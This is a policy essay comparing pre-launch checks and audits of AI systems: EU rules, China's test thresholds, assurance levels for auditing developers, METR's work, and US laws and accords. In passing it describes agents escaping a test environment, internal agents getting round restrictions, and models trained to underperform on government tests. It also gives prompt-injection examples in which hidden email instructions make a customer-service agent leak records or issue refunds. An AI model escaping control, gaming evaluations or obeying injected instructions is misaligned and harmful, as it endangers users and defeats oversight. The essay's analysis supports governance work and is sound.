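As of early December 2026, makers did not yet have to follow any of these procedures. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

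Harmonised standards are European technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a maker who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. For biometrics, the standards also determine whether the maker may avoid a notified body. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards in 2023 and that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published, and the rest were still in development.

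The remaining standards may not be ready by December 2027, but the rules will apply anyway. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. If the standards and common specifications for biometrics are still missing by then, every new biometric system on the high-risk list will need outside assessment. Makers of job-application software would still assess themselves, but with less guidance on what counts as good enough.

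The people who write the standards therefore have a good deal of influence. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Full conformity assessment also requires enough qualified assessors. As a stopgap, Parliament and Council allow bodies already notified under the Annex I product laws to assess the AI in those products, if they have shown sufficient independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each designation will cover particular types of AI, with separate codes for biometrics, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents.

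Cost estimates are rough. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. This is much more than $100 for a repeat run of automated tests, but most of the duties that create these costs also apply to companies that assess themselves. We therefore can't use the estimate to work out how much a notified body would add.

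A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Some systems could therefore remain in use for years without the assessment that the Act requires of newer competitors.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act fits in

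Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Products in its ordinary class, which covers most of the market, need only the maker's own assessment. The checks are stricter for three other classes:

- **Important, class I**, which includes password managers and routers. The maker may self-assess only by applying the relevant harmonised standards, common specifications or certification scheme.
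- **Important, class II**, which includes firewalls. An outside body must take part.
- **Critical**, which includes smartcards. The Commission can require a European cybersecurity certificate, and until it does so the class II rules apply.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap when a product covered by the first is also a high-risk AI system. If the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and its declaration of conformity shows this, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Parliament and Council copied this rule into the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find. The maker still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

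The AI Act's procedure normally covers both sets of security requirements, but an exception stops makers from using it to avoid a stricter check. Class I includes biometric readers for access control, so the stadium system might belong there. If so, a maker that applied every AI standard and chose internal control under the AI Act would still need an outside check of the product's security unless it had also applied the standards that class I requires.

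The customer-service agent, which has access to thousands of customers' addresses, could probably be sold in Europe without a compulsory security assessment under either law. It isn't high-risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act generally covers a supplier's online service only when that service is part of a product.

### China's approval by question bank

China already requires a form of approval before launch, much of it based on tests. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, they submit their results and can't open the service until the filing goes through.

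A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and gives the assessment numerical thresholds, carried over from a technical document of 2024.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering 31 kinds of risk | A bank of 2,000 questions, with 1,000 sampled | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500, with 300 sampled | At least 95% refused |
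| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500, with 300 sampled | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items sampled | At least 96% acceptable |

A provider can do this work itself or hire an outside assessor, so the procedure isn't necessarily a third-party audit. The regulator's review of the filing adds an outside check.

The numbers are a clearer target for providers than Article 15, and the limit on refusals is sensible. But the 31 risks mostly concern the content of a model's output, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass and still disclose a shop's customer records in response to hidden instructions in an email.

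The pass mark would be far too lenient for that kind of attack. At 90%, a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. An agent that leaked customer records in 100 of 1,000 attacks would be unfit for sale, because attackers can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. China's system is good evidence that a government can require tests before launch, but much weaker evidence that the products that pass are secure.

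### Is it only paperwork?

Critics of the European model object that notified bodies mostly read documents written by the company under assessment. A bad product might be certified because the company's files are in order, while a good one is delayed because the company has a small legal department. They also point to the queues that formed when notified bodies assessed medical devices.

The draft standard on quality management partly supports this criticism. *prEN 18286*, circulated by the Greek standards body ELOT, explains that "quality" in this context can mean compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the international law firm CMS, describes how the draft turns Article 17 into controls over governance, documentation and evidence. A company could satisfy many of these controls without making its product any harder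 to attack.

Defenders can reply that some of the most important facts about a product appear only in documents. Testing a product with hostile emails will not reveal where the maker got its training data or who has the authority to halt a release. A company can also be held to what it has put in writing. If the stadium company writes that it tested the system on 40,000 faces of all skin tones, an auditor can ask for the results, and so can a court after a wrongful arrest.

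Defenders of full assessment can add that an assessor under Annex VII must run its own tests when the maker's are unsatisfactory. Other European standards also combine document review with attack testing. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, a baseline for AI security that requires security testing before release and treats major updates as new releases. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells such testing, but his account fits the defenders' view that a thorough assessment should include automated attacks.

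This reply is more convincing about what a notified body can do than about what it will do. The duty to test begins only when the assessor is dissatisfied, so an easily satisfied assessor may never attack the product. Legislators could fix this by requiring independent attacks in every Annex VII assessment, with published minimum numbers, as in China, but much stricter pass marks.

The criticism that conformity assessment is just paperwork is hardest to answer for internal control, in which a company assesses its own product. A company that makes job-application software, for example, writes the file, checks it and signs the declaration, and market surveillance authorities may not look at any of it until an applicant complains.

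## The case for auditing the developer, not only the product

The company that sells the customer-service agent rents its language model from a big AI developer. A week of automated attacks on the agent, or an assessor's months-long review of its technical file, would reveal little about that developer. It may be training a stronger, unannounced model, or running agents on its own servers with fewer restrictions than any customer's. Brundage and colleagues conclude that outsiders should audit the leading developers as companies, including the systems they never sell.

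The proposal covers "frontier" developers, meaning those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It excludes companies that only build on someone else's model. The auditors would examine the developer's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes decisions and whether staff follow the rules. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If a developer can't account for a tenth of its chips' working time, it may simply keep poor records, or it may be training a model that the auditors haven't seen.

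The paper has almost fifty authors, and several work for organisations that test AI or sell assurance, including AIUC. The lead author, Miles Brundage, launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of this kind (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Unsurprisingly, they want more auditing, but readers can judge their main argument for themselves because it sets out four ways a competent check can mislead.

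### Four abstraction errors

An assessor may judge a company by its best-behaved system, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A developer might sell one carefully tested chat model and keep early versions, customer-specific versions and an internal coding agent that can change files on its servers. A clean report on the chat model would be correct but would not cover the coding agent. A check limited to products on sale also would not have covered the testing environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped before the Hugging Face break-in.

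A report can also go out of date when the model stays the same but the prompts, filters, tools or settings around it change, which is called configuration drift. For example, the developer might send the shop's emails to a large model at night, when the assessor runs the tests, and to a smaller, cheaper one on busy Monday mornings. Or an engineer might loosen a filter that had been blocking harmless messages. Either change could let through an attack that failed the week before.

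Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. For example, the software company could split its agent in two. One half reads customers' emails and has no access to money. The other half issues refunds, but it takes requests only from the first half and never receives text from outsiders. Each half passes when an assessor tests it alone, because the first can't issue refunds and outsiders can't reach the second. Once the company connects them, a hostile email can cause the first half to request a refund, which the second will issue because it trusts requests from the first.

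A developer with strong product security may still have weak company security. Its public service might require logins, limit how fast customers can send requests and monitor for abuse, while the model's weights sit on a research server that anyone with a contractor's stolen password could open. An assessor who attacked only the public service would find few problems and miss the exposed weights.

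The argument for auditing the developer rests mainly on two cases, an unannounced system and a badly guarded research server, because no product test will find either. A test of the complete agent would reveal the unsafe combination of reader and payer, and frequent tests would catch much of the drift, so those errors support company-wide audits less strongly.

An audit of the developer also leaves questions about the product open, such as whether the shop's agent has a cap on refunds. Brundage and colleagues accept this and want their audits to be used alongside checks on particular uses.

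### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors could both report that a developer "manages its risks well", one after three weeks of querying a model and the other after two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart. The table summarises the four levels, with dates and costs estimated in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain.

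| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of one system, from outside, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; safety files, decision records and staff interviews | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and site inspections at short notice |
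| Methods | Tests for dangerous abilities; some red-teaming; reading documents | Repeating some of the developer's own tests; heavier red-teaming; comparing policy with practice | Constant automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Checks on the hardware; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
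| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Completely new ways of evading the checks |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Possible in January 2026 | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

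For example, a developer might require its head of security to approve every release. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the rule and mostly takes the company's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor asks for the approval records of a few releases and interviews the people who signed them. At AAL-3, the auditor can follow the next release decision as the company makes it. At AAL-4, the auditor allows that the company may have forged the records, and relies on logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

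In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible, and the dates in the table assume heavy investment in the methods soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1, the lowest of the four levels, as the peak of industry practice in January 2026. They admit that some other professions wouldn't count such work as an audit. One of the few examples they give is a review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

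### What outsiders examined in 2026

Government institutes do some of the testing before release. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. In a few cases the institutes saw internal documents or the model's written-out reasoning. American developers take part voluntarily, and developers often update their systems without letting outsiders check them again.

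METR does similar work from outside government. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports since 2023 on the abilities of particular models. METR worked with the developer on twelve of them, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and wrote the other three, about Chinese models, without the companies' involvement. Only two of the fifteen are from 2026, one on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

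METR's broader work in 2026 comes closer to an audit of the developer. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. It covered the AI agents these companies use internally and the risk of a "rogue deployment" (roughly, agents running without the company's permission or control). METR takes no payment for such exercises, though developers have given it free access to models.

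The approach that METR now recommends involves three questions:

- What do the developer's internal incidents reveal, and might its training methods have hidden evidence of something worse?
- Could the developer's internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI speeding up the developer's own research?

To answer the first question, an assessor might collect every recorded case in which an internal agent tried to get round a restriction, then ask how staff noticed each case and how many similar cases they could have missed. Testing the customer-service agent, however thoroughly, would not produce this information. METR has gone beyond asking questions and has red-teamed the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

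The February pilot had some features of an AAL-2 audit, since it looked at how companies use AI and not just at one model. But it covered four companies at once in a single month, and an AAL-2 audit takes months at least. METR's second exercise, which ran from August to October, may have been long enough, but an AAL-2 auditor would also have to repeat some of the developer's tests and check its release decisions against its policies. Neither METR nor any developer appears to have claimed that either exercise reached AAL-2. As of early December 2026, it seems likely that some outside work has gone past AAL-1 in scope but that nobody has completed an AAL-2 audit.

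Developers may soon give outside evaluators longer access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners set out their conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier company to admit several evaluating organisations and let them examine incidents and working practices as well as models. They also want evaluators to be able to publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.

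### What American laws and bills require

Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, they must undergo an independent third-party audit every year.

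California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose most of the same duties as Illinois SB 315 but don't require its annual audit. Under those two laws, developers assess their own risks and publish the results. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

How much the audit will achieve depends on what the auditor has to judge. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with cyberattacks, but runs a weak test every time, an auditor who looked only at compliance might have to report that the developer had kept its promise.

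In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would give auditors a wider job. It would require each frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a private verification organisation, licensed by CAISI's director, for an audit every six months. The verifier would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough.

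The draft gives verifiers a right of access to systems, staff and unredacted records, with narrow limits to protect trade secrets. If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the director, and the developer would then have seven days to respond. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

Under the draft, a developer's safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass poisoning, which is much harder than checking a signature. The draft also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of a few listed routes such as weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. A leak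 of one shop's customer records would fall far outside that definition.

In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers the part of the draft on frontier developers. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, large developers would need annual independent audits of whether they follow their frameworks. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by licensed verifiers. PolicyRisk gives the threshold for very large developers as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development.

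Neither proposal was close to becoming law in the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The June draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If Congress passed it in that form, it might displace the Illinois audit before or soon after it first took place.

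### An annual audit is not a check before launch

None of these laws and bills appears to require a developer to get an auditor's approval before releasing a model. Audits follow a calendar schedule, separate from the developer's own duties at each launch.

| Law or bill | Outside audit | At each launch |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None | The developer publishes its own report |
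| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The developer publishes its own report |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Every six months, and when the director asks for one | The developer publishes its own report, which must mention any third party it used |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Every year, with continuing assessment of very large developers | The developer publishes its own report |

If a developer releases a model in March 2028 after skipping half of its promised tests, and its Illinois auditor arrives in November, customers will already have used the model for eight months. The federal draft shortens the wait and lets the director order an extra audit after an incident or a substantial change to a model, but even that audit could come after the launch.

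An annual audit can affect future launches, though it's a poor way to stop one dangerous model from reaching the public. If the auditor compares the tests the developer promised with its records for every release that year, managers have a reason to run the tests next time. The audit may also catch problems that aren't tied to a launch, such as a poorly secured research server.

Brundage and colleagues don't think a yearly visit is enough either. They would match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and carry out a further review when the developer trained or released a model or had a serious incident. Software would monitor settings and filters continuously. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depended on, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them changed. For example, if they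 had approved a model with a particular filter, removing the filter would suspend the approval until someone had reviewed the model again.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

A $1 million audit would be absurd for a twelve-person company with a customer-service agent, and none of these proposals would require one. For a developer that just meets the federal draft's revenue threshold, two such audits a year would cost 0.4% of revenue. Its engineers would also spend time finding records and answering questions. Cost is a more serious problem when audits are voluntary, because careful developers pay for them and careless ones don't. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation.

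Developers have better reason to worry about secrecy. An auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them or have them stolen, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Other industries have ways to reduce these risks. Before a merger, for example, a small team may read a rival's confidential files in a sealed-off room, and its members then stay out of decisions where that knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. Software can also help. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets each side protect its own material during a test, though only on small models not in commercial use.

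Secrecy can also hide bad news. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details from evaluators' reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

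That seems too strong, since publishing the details of an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. METR takes a more practical approach. It states in its February report that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they at least learn whether the missing material mattered. The federal draft would give the public less information, because it exempts audit reports given to CAISI from freedom-of-information requests.

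The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, which may include specialists in training data, chips, biological risks and server security. An audit team without a biologist, for example, can't properly judge the developer's safeguards against biological weapons. He also thinks auditors need to talk to staff more than they need documents, and interviews are difficult to automate.

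Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from other firms. Many companies already test server security, so they could do that part of the work without a new profession being created. Former employees of AI developers could help with narrow technical questions, even where their past jobs should rule them out as lead auditors. There are also few frontier developers, and METR covered four of them in a month, though its pilot dealt with only one kind of risk.

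Some states have started to prepare. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026, one to develop standards for verifiers and another to create a public register of AI auditors and ban unregistered ones. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. Standards will matter as much as the number of auditors. Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria yet for auditing a frontier developer. Without them, Illinois auditors in 2028 may find it much easier to check that a developer ran its promised tests than to judge whether the tests were any good.

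## The case against a compulsory check before launch

Opponents of a compulsory check before launch first point out that there are no accepted criteria yet for auditing a frontier developer, and that a legal duty to pass an audit is only as useful as the audit. They can support outside testing and still object to a law that keeps a product off the market until an outside body approves it. They would rely instead on voluntary tests, gradual release and the courts.

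If a legislature had written a security test into law in early 2024, when most AI products were chatbots that only answered questions, the law might have required 1,000 hostile questions and allowed ten bad answers. The customer-service agent could pass that test today and still obey an instruction hidden in a customer's email, because the test includes no emails or refund tool. The company's engineers would have to keep preparing for the old test, and shop owners might take a pass as proof of security.

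China's rules are partly out of date. Their pass marks date from 2024 and mostly concern the content a model generates, but many products can now also take actions. AIUC, by contrast, can replace a poor test at its next quarterly revision.

A test written into law can soon go out of date. Legislators can avoid this by leaving the details to a body that can change them, as the EU did in the AI Act, but companies may then have to wait to learn what the test will be. Most of the technical standards that should supply the AI Act's details are late. Opponents can fairly argue that a test that is outdated or not yet defined is a poor basis for banning a sale.

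### Who can afford to comply

Suppose an outside assessment costs $50,000. That is 2.5% of annual revenue for a twelve-person company with revenue of $2 million, but 0.00025% for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. Waiting could cost the small company far more than the fee. If it spends $150,000 a month on salaries and rent, six months without sales would cost it $900,000, and it might run out of money before the assessor finished. The large developer could rely on income from its other products in the meantime.

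David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused a leading developer of seeking this kind of advantage. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers that would include compulsory outside testing and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

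Anthropic could profit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. That is a reason to check whom the rules cover, but it doesn't make them bad. The Illinois audit applies only to large frontier developers, and the federal discussion draft has a revenue threshold, so a twelve-person company would pay nothing under either. The argument that compliance costs keep small companies out of the market is much stronger against a rule that every AI agent must pass a six-month assessment before sale.

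Even a revenue threshold might affect competition, since a developer approaching it would face a sudden new expense. Legislators could weaken the objection about cost by phasing in the duties or paying part of a smaller company's costs, but these measures would not improve a poor test.

### What a delay holds back

Trump has objected to delay because he fears losing ground to China. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an earlier version of an executive order on AI and told reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026).

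Delay can also make people less secure. Suppose a researcher discovers on Monday that the customer-service agent leaks addresses, and the company has a repair ready by Wednesday. If the law requires approval of every new version, shops will have to keep using the leaky one until an assessor has approved the repair. Delaying a model that is good at finding software flaws raises a similar problem on a larger scale, because hospitals and banks could use it to find holes in their own systems before attackers do.

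A sensible law would let companies release urgent fixes immediately and have them reviewed later. The AI Act already requires a full reassessment only for substantial changes. But someone has to decide whether a change is substantial, and a cautious lawyer may tell the company to wait when its engineers would have released the fix.

Opponents prefer staged release, in which a company starts with a few users and adds more as it learns. For example, the company might give its agent to twenty shops with a refund cap of $20, then read the logs for two weeks before raising the cap to $200. Real customers write emails that no tester would think of, so the company might find problems that a laboratory would miss. The method works best when early mistakes are small and reversible, as a $20 refund is. It is a poor way to test a face-recognition system, because early mistakes could get innocent people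 arrested. It might also miss some attacks, because a patient attacker could wait until all the shops have the agent.

### Three voluntary arrangements in the United States

The American government has mostly chosen the voluntary approach. In September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By then the government had made several arrangements with developers.

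In May 2026 the US government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, test their powerful models. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before they reached the market. This was a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. However, CAISI is not a regulator. No federal law requires developers to sign such agreements, and CAISI can't block a release, whatever the test results.

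**The June executive order.** Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's full text, tells agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at tasks such as breaking into computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

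- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early and can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, called the cut to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" and for advocates like Sacks. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's summary, describes access up to 30 days before public release, but the order counts back from the release to trusted partners. That release may come earlier, so the public may still wait longer than 30 days.

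A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order. One clause rules out reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for any compulsory licence, permit or clearance before release. The order's framework measures a model's ability to attack computers, not how well a product resists attack, so it would not apply even if the customer-service agent leaked every address in its database.

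**The September accord.** On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

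1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking other systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
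4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies have long used a similar structure for their finances, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. This structure lets bad news reach the directors even if a manager would rather bury it. However, the accord doesn't specify what qualifications the auditor needs. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, recommend more active oversight by directors. They work for EY, an accounting firm that could sell the audits.

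The accord that top tech firms signed to "self-police" AI development creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

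| Arrangement | What a participating company does | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Lets the government test its models | CAISI can't block the release |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Gives the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber abilities | No penalty under the order |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Sets up internal checks, an outside audit and a board committee | It breaks a public promise, with no penalty set |

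Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have an incentive to expose each other's failures and the expertise to notice them. But they also share an interest in rules that are easy to meet, and a company with problems of its own may hesitate to accuse another.

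Some supporters of light regulation welcomed this direction. The White House and leading AI companies produced a voluntary document that would lead towards self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an October article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the document "in many ways a positive step" but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

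### A framework that outsiders can't read

The government presented the June order's voluntary framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported two days later that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this.

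The NSA has good reasons to keep parts of its review secret. If the NSA published its exact tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government worries about most. There seems to be less reason to keep developers from knowing how long a review takes, who conducts it or how to dispute the result.

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump to publish the framework in September. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that some parts may need to stay confidential, but warns that sharing the rest only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and may "enable regulatory capture". Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's plan for compulsory rules. The signatories included free-market groups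 such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as consumer groups that usually want more regulation.

The letter reveals a weakness in the entry-barrier argument for voluntary schemes. Complying with a published law costs a small developer money, but the developer can at least read the law and plan for it. A private understanding between officials and six large companies could be harder for a newcomer to deal with, even if no one has to join.

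Participation may not be entirely optional. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that OpenAI paused the rollout of a general-use model, which it had not planned to restrict, at the White House's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress. The White House has denied conducting oversight of AI models, and said in a social media post that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

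One paused rollout doesn't prove that a licensing system exists. Still, a company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill, may find a request from the White House hard to refuse. If so, it faces much of the delay of a compulsory check, but with no published standard to meet and no clear right of appeal. People who oppose compulsory checks because they distrust officials have good reason to dislike this arrangement too.

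### Investigations and lawsuits after launch

Opponents of checks before launch would instead punish careless companies that cause harm, mostly under existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special AI law. If the maker of the customer-service agent advertised that the agent never disclosed personal data, and it then did, the FTC could investigate the claim. The FTC might also treat a broken promise under the September accord as deception, as it has done with companies that broke their own privacy policies.

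In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

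This is decent evidence that enforcement can influence a company before any court has ruled. A subpoena also gives investigators the legal power to demand records, which most outside evaluators lack. The evaluators who looked into OpenAI's agents had to agree their questions with the company in advance.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). If California wins, other developers will have a strong financial reason to guard their test environments better.

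The suit came four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, too late to prevent it, and a final judgment could take years. But the case is also awkward for supporters of checks before launch. The agents escaped during testing, so a rule that applied only when a product went on sale might not have prevented the break-in.

Lawsuits deter carelessness only to the extent that careless companies get caught and can pay. Suppose better testing would cost the maker of the customer-service agent $50,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a leak that does $10 million of damage to shoppers. The expected damage is $100,000, so the testing is worth the money. But if victims can trace only a quarter of such leaks to their source, the company's expected bill falls to $25,000, and it saves money by skipping the tests. If the company has only $1 million in assets, its expected bill is at most $10,000, even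 if victims trace every leak. Insurance could narrow the gap between the expected damage and the company's expected bill if the law made companies buy it and insurers charged careless ones more.

The case for relying on enforcement afterwards is weak for harms that compensation can't undo, such as a wrongful arrest or the theft of face photographs. It is much stronger for an undeserved refund, because the shop knows how much it lost and whom to ask for the money.

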